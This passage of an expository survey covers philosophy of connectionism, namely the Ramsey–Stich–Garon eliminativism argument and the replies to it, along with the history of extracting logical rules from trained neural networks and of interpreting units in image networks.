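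Smolensky also suggested a condition of the kind that McCulloch's theory lacked. A system's internal states represent its environment truly to the extent that the system meets its goals, such as predicting what comes next, across varied conditions. A lamp wired to two switches has no such goals, so its light is not a representation. The proposal makes truth a matter of degree, and Smolensky accepted that one generally cannot trace a failure to any particular state. We therefore cannot use it to decide whether the single unit misrepresents its environment when its seat-belt sensor has stuck.

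### Ramsey, Stich and Garon's two networks

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's article, Stephen Stich said the consequences were more radical than Smolensky had suggested. Eliminativism is the view that beliefs, like phlogiston, do not exist. Two years later, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave the full argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if a certain kind of connectionist model is the right account of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They did not argue that the models were right.

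Their argument starts from propositional modularity, their term for three features they take to be part of the everyday idea of a belief. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while keeping the rest. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is a belief that something in particular is the case. And they help cause behaviour and other beliefs.

Two of their examples show what this requires. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which he used.

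To show how a network could violate these assumptions, Ramsey, Stich and Garon built Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encoded a sentence's subject and the other eight encoded its predicate. They trained the network by backpropagation on 16 sentences until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The table gives the training answers and the codes for the predicates. A dash marks a combination not in the training set.

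| Predicate | Code | Active inputs | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| have paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| have legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | – | false |
| have fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| have scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | – | true |
| have fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| have gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |
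| have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 | 3 | – | – | true |

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted Network A with a semantic network, an older kind of memory model with one node for each stored proposition. Deleting a node deletes its proposition, and one can ask whether a given search activated that node. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents any one proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped cause an output. Network B's weights differ from Network A's in many places, and none of these differences is the belief that fish have eggs.

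Psychologists and ordinary people make generalisations about everyone who believes that dogs have fur. Philosophers call a predicate that can figure in such generalisations projectable. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly different lists. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. If so, "believes that dogs have fur" does not pick out a natural class.

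### One rule behind sixteen answers

Network A needed its hidden layer because no single threshold unit could learn all 16 answers. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Fish have legs" and "Dogs have scales" are false. A single unit can't separate the two pairs because the input codes of the true sentences have the same sum as those of the false ones, as in XOR.

The whole training set is also an XOR. A sentence is true exactly when its subject is fish or its predicate has at least four active inputs, but not both. All 16 sentences can be arranged along one direction by a value s, which is the number of active predicate inputs, plus 4 if the subject is fish. A unit can compute s because the third input is on only for fish. Every true sentence has an s of 4 or 6, and every false one has 2, 8 or 10. Two hidden threshold units are enough, one firing when s is at least 3 and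 the other when s is at most 6.5, with an AND unit as the output.

Network A may not have learned this rule, since four hidden units allow many other solutions. But the rule matches the network's outputs on the two sentences outside the training set that Ramsey and colleagues report. The network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", for which s is 4, and rejected "Cats have scales", for which s is 2.

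The rule supports their claim that a network can give 16 correct answers without storing 16 items. It also makes Network A a poor model of belief, because a network could sort these sentences by counting active inputs, and that count depends on how the sentences are encoded, not on what they mean.

The added sentence, "Fish have eggs", has an s of 7. The hand-built network, whose upper limit is 6.5, would classify it as false. Raising the limit to 7.5 would change that answer to true without changing any of the other 16. This one number makes the difference, but it doesn't represent the proposition that fish have eggs, because raising it would also make the network classify as true any other sentence about fish whose predicate has three active inputs.

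### Could the propositions be stored separately after all?

Ramsey and colleagues considered several versions of the objection that their networks do store propositions separately. One compares Network A with a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Inspecting the memory wouldn't reveal where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system could erase it without affecting other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely.

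On another version, the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. Each input sentence produces four activation values, which define a point in a four-dimensional activation space. For "Dogs have fur" in Network A, the values were 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last even when we aren't thinking about them. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today. But a network has at most one pattern of activity at a time, and it produces the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only when it receives that sentence.

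A better candidate is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts even when the pattern is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. They answered that dispositions in a network are not separate causes. When the network responds to one sentence, there is no obvious sense in which its disposition to respond to a second sentence did or did not contribute. Nothing in the network corresponds to Clouseau using the belief about the train but not the one about the hotel.

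The argument depends mostly on this last reply, which slightly overstates the case for Network A. An input that is off contributes nothing, whatever its weights are. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", eight of its 16 inputs are on, so half of the 64 weights between the input and hidden layers have no effect. These include the weights from inputs that are on only for fish or only for cats, so some of what the network has learned about fish is inactive when the question is about dogs. Even so, the network doesn't have a separate part for each proposition. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active inputs, as well as everything beyond the hidden layer.

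Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked the same step. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and weights that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

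One possible reply is that anything in such a network that can be switched separately is, to that extent, not distributed. In the hand-built network above, for instance, the movable limit is a single number in an identifiable place. But this reply risks making the original thesis true by definition. If "distributed" means that nothing in the storage can vary separately, then distributed storage is trivially not discrete, and the open question is whether trained networks are distributed in that sense, which two small networks can't settle.

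### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Frances Egan accepted that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behavior by their beliefs and desires, is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she denied that this commitment concerns the parts of a network. Ramsey and colleagues argued that because no identifiable part of the network represents a single proposition, the representation of a proposition causes nothing. Egan pointed out that this follows only if a cause must be a discrete part, and that they gave no argument for that assumption.

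She compared beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In molecular genetics, the gene is a distinct cause of the disease, even if the chemical structure that realises it is an arbitrary collection from the point of view of biochemistry, whose laws need not mention it. In the same way, a belief could be a distinct cause in psychology even if the weights that realise it have no distinct role in the theory of networks.

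Egan also found no evidence that ordinary people have views about how the brain realises beliefs. By about the age of six, children can explain other people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, without any theory of mental architecture. On her account, folk psychology requires only internal states that play the right causal roles. A robot that Martians operate by remote control would fail this test, since its own states don't cause its behaviour, but a connectionist network could pass it.

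Martin Davies argued that a person who grasps a concept must have one common internal state at work in every inference that uses it. Smolensky's coffee vectors would not qualify because they vary with context. Egan replied, much as before, that by common sense we credit people with mastery of a concept without assuming anything about the mechanism. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, disputed the description of common sense itself, arguing that everyday beliefs are moderately holistic and only partly discrete.

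The gene analogy shows that Ramsey and colleagues needed a further premise, but not that Network A has beliefs. Geneticists can establish that the gene is a cause by comparing people with and without it. Doing the same for a network would require a way to remove only the belief that dogs have fur and observe what changes.

Andy Clark proposed a test on which, roughly, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that this test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same result. Suppose Clouseau relied on the belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief caused nothing. The problem also affects interventions on networks, where a second pathway may take over when an experimenter disables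 the first.

In the same reply, Stich stopped supporting the last step of the eliminativist argument. Even if common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs, beliefs might still exist. To rule them out, the argument also needs a theory of reference that determines how wrong people can be about something and still be talking about it. A theory that allowed almost no error would imply that nothing described by an imperfect theory exists, while phlogiston could turn out to be oxygen if any amount of error were allowed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had hoped for a theory between these extremes, but Stich now thought that no correct theory of reference existed for such cases.

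In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), a review of a later book by Clark, Stich doubted that the debate depends on what ordinary people think about beliefs, citing forthcoming work with Ted Warfield. If it did, he wrote, philosophers would have to run experiments to find out what people think. He also complained that connectionists rarely explained what they meant by representation. If a hidden pattern represents the input, does it do so better as training goes on, and when does it misrepresent the input? These questions remain even if Egan is right about folk psychology, and they come up again in David Chalmers's later account of propositional attitudes in AI.

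### Agreement as a region of weight space

The argument that networks with the same belief have nothing in common is separate from the argument about causes. Smolensky answered the first in *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995) by looking for a shared property in the geometry of the weights. The idea is easiest to see in a single threshold unit.

Let x be the input code of a sentence p. A unit with weight vector w and threshold θ accepts p exactly when w·x − θ ≥ 0. For a fixed unit, this inequality marks off half of input space. If we instead fix x and vary w and θ, it marks off half of weight space, where each unit is a point given by its weights and threshold, and the sentence supplies the direction along which the space is divided.

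With the codes of Network A, a single unit accepts "Dogs have fur" exactly when

w₁ + w₂ + w₇ + w₈ + w₁₃ + w₁₄ + w₁₅ + w₁₆ ≥ θ.

A unit accepts the sentence if and only if it satisfies this condition, whatever else it accepts. Each further sentence adds a half-space, and the units that give a whole list of answers form the region where the half-spaces overlap. If one list contains another, the longer list's region lies inside the shorter list's. The region for the 16 training sentences is empty because the conditions for the crossed sentences about legs and scales contradict each other.

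Connectionist theory can therefore state the property "accepts that dogs have fur" exactly for single units, and this property supports predictions about learning. Suppose a trainer strengthens a unit's response to "Dogs have fur" by adding 1 to every weight whose input is on. The sum for that sentence rises by 8, the sums for "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur" by 6 each, and the sum for "Fish have scales" by 2. Each increase equals the number of active inputs the sentence shares with "Dogs have fur", so it is the same for every unit, whatever its earlier weights.

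Describing the weights in terms of half-spaces doesn't answer the argument about causes, because one setting of the weights lies in many half-spaces at once and the unit has no separate part for each. The learning example shows this, since strengthening one answer shifts the sums for the others.

### What a hidden layer changes

Network A has 73 adjustable numbers, 68 for the hidden units and five for the output unit. The settings at which it accepts "Dogs have fur" still form a definite region of a 73-dimensional space, but the region need not be a half-space.

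The small XOR network shows why. Swapping its OR and NAND units gives a different point in weight space but the same function. Halfway between these points, the hidden units' weights of 1 and −1 average to 0, and their thresholds of 0.5 and −1.5 average to −0.5. Both hidden units then fire on every input, so the output unit does too, even on (0, 0), where the two original networks output 0.

Averaging the weights of two single units that agree on a sentence always gives a third unit that agrees with them. This is because a flat boundary separates the weight settings that accept an input from those that reject it, and any point between two points on one side of a flat boundary is also on that side. Networks with hidden layers need not have such a boundary, so averaging two that agree on a sentence may give one that disagrees with them.

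The simple law of learning also fails with a hidden layer, because the direction in weight space that most strengthens the response to a sentence then depends on the current weights, whereas in a single unit it is the same everywhere. One can still define the region as the set of networks that output "true" when they receive the sentence, but this only names the disposition that Ramsey and colleagues had already considered. Their claim that such networks share no describable feature was too strong, but with hidden layers the shared feature loses most of what made it useful in the single unit.

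The simple picture still partly holds if the hidden layer stays fixed. The output unit then acts as a single unit with the hidden activations as its inputs, so each sentence again defines a half-space, now in the space of the output unit's weights. But Networks A and B have different hidden layers, so the same sentence gives a different direction in each. Deciding whether those directions mean the same thing requires a way to compare the two activation spaces.

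### Comparing activation spaces

*Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) calls Paul Churchland the "Ambassador of Connectionism to Philosophy". He proposed that concepts are positions or regions in activation space and that nearby points have similar meanings. On this view, two people share a concept to the extent that it occupies similar positions in their activation spaces.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that "similar positions" has no clear meaning when comparing two networks. The networks may have different numbers of units, and even if the numbers match, the axes may stand for different things. Pairing up axes that represent the same property presupposes the sameness of content that the theory was meant to explain.

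Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell offered a way round this in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000). Their method compares distances within each network's activation space, so it doesn't have to match one network's axes to the other's. An experimenter gives both networks the same set of inputs, records the hidden activations and measures the distance between every pair of points in each network. The correlation between the two lists of distances measures how similar the two spaces are. Reordering the units, rotating the space or enlarging it uniformly leaves the correlation unchanged, and the two hidden layers can have different numbers of units.

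They tested the method on networks that learned to sort colours into categories. Networks with different input codes and different numbers of hidden units developed similar arrangements of the colours in their hidden layers. This is an empirical result, since networks that give the same answers need not arrange their inputs alike. Three hidden layers that all allow an output unit to compute XOR illustrate the point:

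| Hidden units | Distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Distance between (0, 1) and (1, 0) | Distance between any other pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR and NAND | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| OR and AND | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| "only the first" and "only the second" | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The layers with NAND and AND have different logical descriptions, because the second unit in one is the negation of the second unit in the other. Their geometry is still the same, with a correlation of 1. The last layer has a correlation of about −0.79 with each of the other two, although all three networks give the same answers. Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks could have diverged in this way but did not.

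The result answers the objection that networks cannot be compared with each other, but it is weaker as an account of meaning, because the experimenter must decide which input to one network corresponds to which input to the other. This is easy when both receive the same colour sample, but the correspondence still comes from outside the geometry. Two copies of the AND unit, one connected to a car's sensors and the other to the switches of a lamp, would match perfectly if the experimenter paired their inputs in order, though they respond to different things. Fodor and Lepore made the related point that a theory of meaning should explain what makes a sentence true, which similarity alone does not do.

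The same measure could compare Networks A and B, using the 120 pairwise distances between the 16 sentences they share. A high correlation would be a shared feature of the kind that Ramsey and colleagues thought connectionist theory could not describe. But it would describe the arrangement of all 16 sentences and would not identify the belief that dogs have fur.

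## Extracting rules from trained networks since 1988

While philosophers argued over whether trained weights could amount to beliefs, engineers were trying to turn weights into rules that people could read. They wanted such rules because it was hard to trust a network when nobody could tell why it had made a decision, and because its knowledge was nearly impossible to transfer to a program that wasn't a network. Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published one of the first methods in 1988.

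### Reading the weights or fitting the behaviour

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and Garcez (2020) call a rule extraction method decompositional if it translates each unit's weights into a rule about that unit's inputs. A pedagogical method ignores the weights and fits rules to the network's outputs on many inputs. Some methods combine the two approaches.

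Suppose two networks compute XOR, one with hidden units for OR and NAND and the other with hidden units for OR and AND. A pedagogical method would give the same rule for both networks, "exactly one input is on", whereas a decompositional method would give different rules for their hidden units. Only the decompositional rules describe how a network reaches its answer, so only they can be used to test the logical reading of units, but they also depend on the assumption that the units behave like gates.

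Saito and Nakano's method, and a similar one that LiMin Fu published in 1991, searched each unit's weights for sets of inputs that guarantee the unit fires. This amounts to listing the unit's minimal firing sets, and some units, such as majority units, have an extremely large number of them. Saito and Nakano kept the search manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) objected that some rules need many conditions. In one of their problems, even the lowest safe limit could have required checking more than 100,000 sets.

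They also noticed that long lists of rules often repeated a simple pattern. In one example, the search returned four rules that together meant "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Their own algorithm looks for such M-of-N rules directly.

### The M-of-N algorithm

Take a unit with inputs A, B, C, D and E, weights of 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 0.2 and −0.1, and a threshold of 9. Towell and Shavlik's algorithm treats it as follows.

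1. **Group similar weights.** The algorithm keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C form one group. D and E stay separate, because their weights differ by 0.3.
2. **Average each group.** A, B and C now each have a weight of 5.0. D and E keep their weights.
3. **Drop groups that cannot matter.** A, B and C can contribute 0, 5, 10 or 15. D and E can raise the sum by at most 0.2 or lower it by at most 0.1, which never moves it across 9, so both go. The algorithm also drops any group that makes no difference to whether the unit is on or off in any training example.
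4. **Refit the threshold.** The algorithm fixes the weights and retrains only the thresholds, using a steep sigmoid, to repair errors from the earlier steps. Nothing needs repair here, since any threshold between 5 and 10 gives the same unit.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit is on if 5.0 times the number of true conditions among A, B and C is more than 9. One true condition gives 5 and two give 10, so this simplifies to "at least 2 of A, B, C".

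The rule matches the original unit on all 32 input combinations. The lowest sum with two of A, B and C on is 9.8, and the highest with only one on is 5.3.

The rule is less likely to match the unit when sums fall close to the threshold. With a threshold of 9.85, the original unit would not fire on B, C and E, whose weights add up to 9.8. Averaging raises that sum to 9.9, so the algorithm would still drop E and produce the same rule, which would be wrong for one combination in 32.

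The algorithm also assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. If A and B are hidden units that each output 0.85, their total contribution of 8.5 is too low to make the unit fire.

Some units have several groups that matter. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, is more than 10. The algorithm rewrites this as three rules: any two from the first group, any one from the first and two from the second, or all of X, Y and Z. These rules cover 19 minimal firing sets. If the rewriting would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum. The result is still a direction with a cut-off, but it has fewer distinct weights than before.

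### Results on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, using 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The other was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, using 1,000 sequences. The table compares their algorithm with their own version of the earlier subset search.

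| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| M-of-N rules' agreement with the network | 99% | 93% |
| Subset rules' agreement with the network | 87% | 86% |
| Number of subset rules | 322 | 364 |

These agreement figures are for training sequences. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks. The rules beat on promoters every other rule-learning method in the comparison, but a standard decision-tree program did equally well on splice junctions.

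Agreement was much lower on training sequences that a network got wrong, where the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. A sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so the promoter rules were right in the other 90% of these cases. This makes them good classifiers but weaker descriptions of the network, because they reproduce what it learned about promoters without most of its errors.

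Towell and Shavlik describe the rules extracted from the promoter network as "somewhat murky" but far easier to understand than the network itself, which had about 3,000 connections. They add that one can rewrite the rules to resemble the weight matrices that biologists already used, which score each nucleotide at each position and add up the scores. So a weighted sum was a natural way to express this knowledge even for the experts.

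### What the starting rules contributed

A program called KBANN built Towell and Shavlik's networks from rules in the biological literature instead of starting with random weights. According to these rules, a promoter needs the right "conformation" and the right "contact", and contact needs matching sequences in two regions, about 35 and 10 nucleotides before the start of the gene. KBANN made a unit for each of these concepts. It gave large weights to the connections in the rules and small weights to others, so that training could find further relevant inputs.

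This head start pointed the network to the inputs and intermediate concepts that were likely to matter, and it supplied the names in the extracted rules. The same algorithm could find the rule "at least 2 of A, B, C" in a network trained from random weights, but A, B and C might be hidden units that nobody knew how to interpret.

The names remain correct only if training doesn't change what the units respond to. Towell and Shavlik found that units usually kept their meanings in the networks they examined, but cited earlier work suggesting that this may not hold in general. Garcez and Odense (2025) point out in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* that, with any method that builds rules into the weights, nothing guarantees that the rules will survive training.

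Much of the network's accuracy still came from training. The original promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they were right only half of the time. The experiments show that a network built from rules can learn from data and still yield readable rules. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces units that can be read as rules.

### Units that match no single conjunction

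In *Deductron*, Rychlik (2018) also began with a logical design. He wrote a conventional program to decode a toy script in which only the top halves of the letters X and O are visible, then converted it into a network. Next, he trained networks of the same type from examples, partly by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer changes that worsen the result as it proceeds. The weights could only be −1, 0 or 1.

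A unit in the Deductron's first layer fires when its weighted sum plus a bias is 0 or less. If the bias equals the number of −1 weights, this total is the number of inputs with weight 1 that are on plus the number with weight −1 that are off. The unit then fires only if every input with weight 1 is off and every input with weight −1 is on, so it computes a conjunction.

Some training runs produced a decoder logically equivalent to the handwritten one. Others produced units that match no conjunction, such as one that fires when

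x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₅ + 1 ≤ 0.

The unit's conditions are not-x₁, x₂, not-x₃, not-x₄ and x₅. Two of the weights are −1 but the bias is only 1, so the total is one less than the number of conditions that fail. The unit therefore fires if at least four of the five hold. Rychlik notes that an OR of several conjunctions can express such a unit. This one needs five conjunctions of four conditions each, or one M-of-N rule. In another learned unit, the total is never below 2, so the unit never fires and its rule is "false".

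The same thing happens in a logic with degrees of truth. Leandro (2016), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics*, studied units that add their inputs and clip the result to between 0 and 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values can be any number in that range, some of these units are exact conjunctions and others are exact disjunctions. The unit that computes x₂ + x₃ − x₁ is neither. Leandro's best formulas for it, such as "x₃ or (x₂ and not x₁)", are right in seven of the eight cases with on-or-off inputs. In all eight cases, the unit outputs 1 exactly when at least two of not-x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true, so a counting rule describes it on those inputs but a single AND or OR does not.

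These failures show that AND and OR describe single units poorly, not that the units lack a logical description. But the M-of-N rule is exact only for on-or-off inputs. If x₁ is 0 and the other two inputs are 0.3, Leandro's unit outputs 0.6, which a rule that counts true conditions cannot produce.

### Rule length in deep networks

Odense and Garcez applied M-of-N rules to each layer of several deep networks. Some were convolutional networks, in which each early unit receives input from a small patch of an image. The units have graded outputs, so the method first turns them into true-or-false conditions. It chooses the cut-off for a unit that best separates the network's final answers. It then chooses the cut-offs for that unit's inputs that best predict whether the unit is above its own cut-off.

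The method uses the weights to decide which rules to try. It ranks the inputs by the size of their weights, negates those with negative weights, and checks only M-of-N rules about the top N inputs, for every M and N. For n inputs, that is roughly n² rules instead of a number that grows exponentially. These rules are sure to include the best one if every combination of inputs can occur, but may not if the inputs are correlated.

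The method chooses the rule with the lowest value of

error + β × complexity.

The error is the fraction of test inputs on which the rule disagrees with the unit. The complexity is the logarithm of the rule's length when written as an OR of ANDs, divided by the largest possible value. Raising β favours shorter rules.

For one unit in a network trained on small pictures of clothing, a low β gave a 5-of-13 rule. A higher β gave a 3-of-4 rule with about 1.7 times as many errors, and a very high β gave a single condition with about five times as many. Written out in full, these rules have 6,435, 12 and 1 conditions, counting repeats.

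In the inner layers, Odense and Garcez often found no rule that was both short and accurate enough. They concluded that a general method of explaining a network's internal logic through rules "may be impossible". The final layer was much easier, and rules using as few as three of its 128 inputs were often more than 99% accurate. But for a unit that picks out one digit in ten, always predicting "off" would already be about 90% accurate. The three inputs are also hidden units, which need explaining too.

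The pessimistic conclusion depends partly on the measure of complexity. "At least 5 of these 13" is easy to state, but it is scored by its expanded form, which has 6,435 conditions, and a majority rule gets almost the worst score possible. A measure that treated counting rules as simple would make some of the inner units look simpler, but not those whose weights are too unequal for a count or whose exact output matters to the next layer.

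### How hard it is to explain a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to explain single perceptrons, multilayer networks of ReLU units, and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. All inputs were true or false.

| Question about a model | Perceptron | Multilayer network | Decision diagram |
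|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change the answer? | easy | NP-complete | easy |
| Do these inputs alone guarantee the answer? | easy | coNP-complete | easy |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest does the model accept? | #P-complete | #P-complete | easy |

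"Easy" means the time needed grows only as a power of the model's size. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem that fast. Computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and #P-complete counting problems are the hardest of the four.

The perceptron is easy to explain because its weights rank its inputs. For example, a unit with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5 has a sum of 10 when all four inputs are on. Switching off the heaviest input leaves 6 and switching off the next leaves 3, so it takes at least two flips to stop the unit from firing. The two heaviest inputs guarantee firing because they add up to 7, but no single input is enough.

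This works even if the unit has a huge number of minimal firing sets, because explaining one decision requires only one of them. When all 21 inputs of a majority unit are on, any 11 of them form a smallest sufficient set.

No such ranking exists for a multilayer network, because one input's effect can depend on the other inputs. Multilayer networks can implement any logic circuit, so questions about them are at least as hard as the same questions about circuits, and a network with an exact logical description may still be very hard to explain.

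Counting is the exception, since it is #P-complete for both perceptrons and multilayer networks. Even so, algorithms can count exactly in reasonable time for a perceptron with small whole-number weights, and can approximate the count efficiently for any perceptron. Under standard assumptions, neither is possible for multilayer networks. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption, finding the smallest change is harder in general for 36-layer networks than for six-layer ones if the weights have limited precision.

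These results concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. They also measure computing time, not how well a person understands the answer. For a majority unit with 10,001 inputs, all on, a computer can find a smallest sufficient set immediately, but the set has 5,001 members. Rule-like models are also not automatically easier to explain. Finding a smallest sufficient set is easy for a perceptron but NP-complete for decision diagrams, even when they are decision trees.

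### Hidden units that support deductions

Some small networks develop units with readable logical roles without starting from any rules. In *Logical Information Cells I*, Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021) trained networks on a task based on recordings from monkeys' brains. The 55 inputs simulate neurons that respond to a pointing movement. The network must identify the direction of the movement and whether the eye, the hand or both made it.

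In a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, 35 units had an output that kept the same sign in every direction for two of the three conditions but could be positive or negative for the third. If such a unit is always positive for "hand" and "both", a negative output means the condition is "eye", but a positive output could occur under any of the three. The layer therefore needs many units to cover every direction.

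Adding a second hidden layer of 25 units gave clearer results, and Belfiore and colleagues could translate the activity of 23 units into propositions. One unit's output was always positive for "eye" and always negative for "hand". A positive output therefore implies "eye or both", and a negative output implies "hand or both". Three such units, one for each pair of conditions, are enough to deduce the right answer every time. With a third hidden layer, some units separated one condition from the other two regardless of direction.

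The network did not need this logic to perform well. When Belfiore and colleagues doubled the second hidden layer to 50 units, most of the logical organisation disappeared, but the network still did the task well. The logic also largely failed to develop when they changed the coding of the answers. The original code placed the three conditions at the corners of an equilateral triangle, equally far apart, while the new one placed them at −1, 0 and 1 on a single output, with "hand" in the middle. The network still classified all three conditions successfully, but an observer could no longer deduce "hand" from its hidden units.

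The results were similar on a second task, about whether coloured bars overlap. Networks with three hidden layers developed logical units. Shallower networks also performed well, but they used something closer to Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves.

Belfiore and colleagues looked for evidence that the networks use this logic as well as displaying it. In the bar task, units with more logical value tended to have larger weights. For groups of three units that were enough to classify every case, combining their output weights with their logical roles reproduced the correct classification. This is stronger evidence than the activity patterns alone, though it doesn't show what would happen if someone disabled those units. The researchers acknowledge that the readings also depend on which propositions they look for. They chose "eye", "hand" and "both" before deciding which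 units counted as logical.

### Logical semantics in 2025 and 2026

Garcez and Odense propose a general definition of what it means for a network to encode a set of logical sentences. It has three parts. An encoding map assigns to each network state the possible situations it represents. The second part selects the states that matter, such as those in which a recurrent network settles. An aggregation function then combines the situations for the selected states into one set. The network encodes the sentences if this set contains exactly the situations in which they are all true.

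In one example, a network has two units, A and B, each standing for a proposition of the same name, and it ends up alternating between both on and both off. If the aggregation function accepts either situation, the network encodes "A and B are both true or both false". If the function requires both situations at once, the same weights encode a contradiction.

The choice of encoding map is even freer. If a network settles into a single state, one can map that state to whatever situations make a chosen set of sentences true. Without restrictions on the map, the network encodes every consistent theory, and the definition becomes empty. Garcez and Odense suggest accepting only maps that are relevant to what the network learns from its data, but they report that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this.

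Some classes of network correspond exactly to a logic. Hopfield networks, which settle into states of low "energy", are equivalent to penalty logic. Each sentence in penalty logic has a weight, and the preferred situations are those in which the violated sentences have the lowest total weight. This gives something like Smolensky's soft constraints an exact logical form, but only by making numerical weights part of the logic.

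For ordinary classifiers, Garcez and Odense treat each training example as a sentence, such as "this image shows a cat", and training as a search for a situation that makes all the sentences true. The inputs determine what the sentences are about and the outputs determine their truth values, so this mapping between network and logic is far from arbitrary, but it gives no meaning to the hidden units. As in pedagogical extraction, the logic describes the network's answers but not how the network reaches them.

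Work from 2026 has made individual units easier to read without supplying the missing conditions. Elser and Lal's two-valued units need no cut-off, but someone still has to decide what a unit's +1 represents. Other researchers have recovered Boolean formulas from networks of ReLU units.

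## Single units or directions in image networks, 2013–2022

Rule extraction works best when each input already has a name, such as a nucleotide at a known position in a DNA sequence. The inputs to an image network are pixels, and its hidden units have no names, so researchers had to find out what a unit responds to before they could read it as a logic gate or a direction.

Most image networks of this period were convolutional. A unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what those images had in common. If they all showed dogs, researchers called the unit a dog detector.

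### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption that single units are better to inspect than other directions in activation space. They replaced the output of a single unit with a randomly weighted sum of all the units in the layer and collected the images for which this sum was largest. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet, which classifies photographs.

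In both networks, the images with the highest values along a random direction looked as closely related as those that most strongly activated a unit. For one random direction, for example, the images were of digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units.

This was a problem for the logical reading, which depends on "this unit is on" being a meaningful condition. It gave the directional reading only limited support, because if every direction is meaningful, we learn little from finding that a particular one is. The evidence was also limited to the few images that scored highest along each direction, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that such images don't explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

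### Rotating the activation space

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled a set of images with labels for about 1,200 concepts, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit, they chose a cut-off that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. This marks a region in each image, which they compared with the region labelled with a concept:

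IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both areas are totals over the whole dataset. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04.

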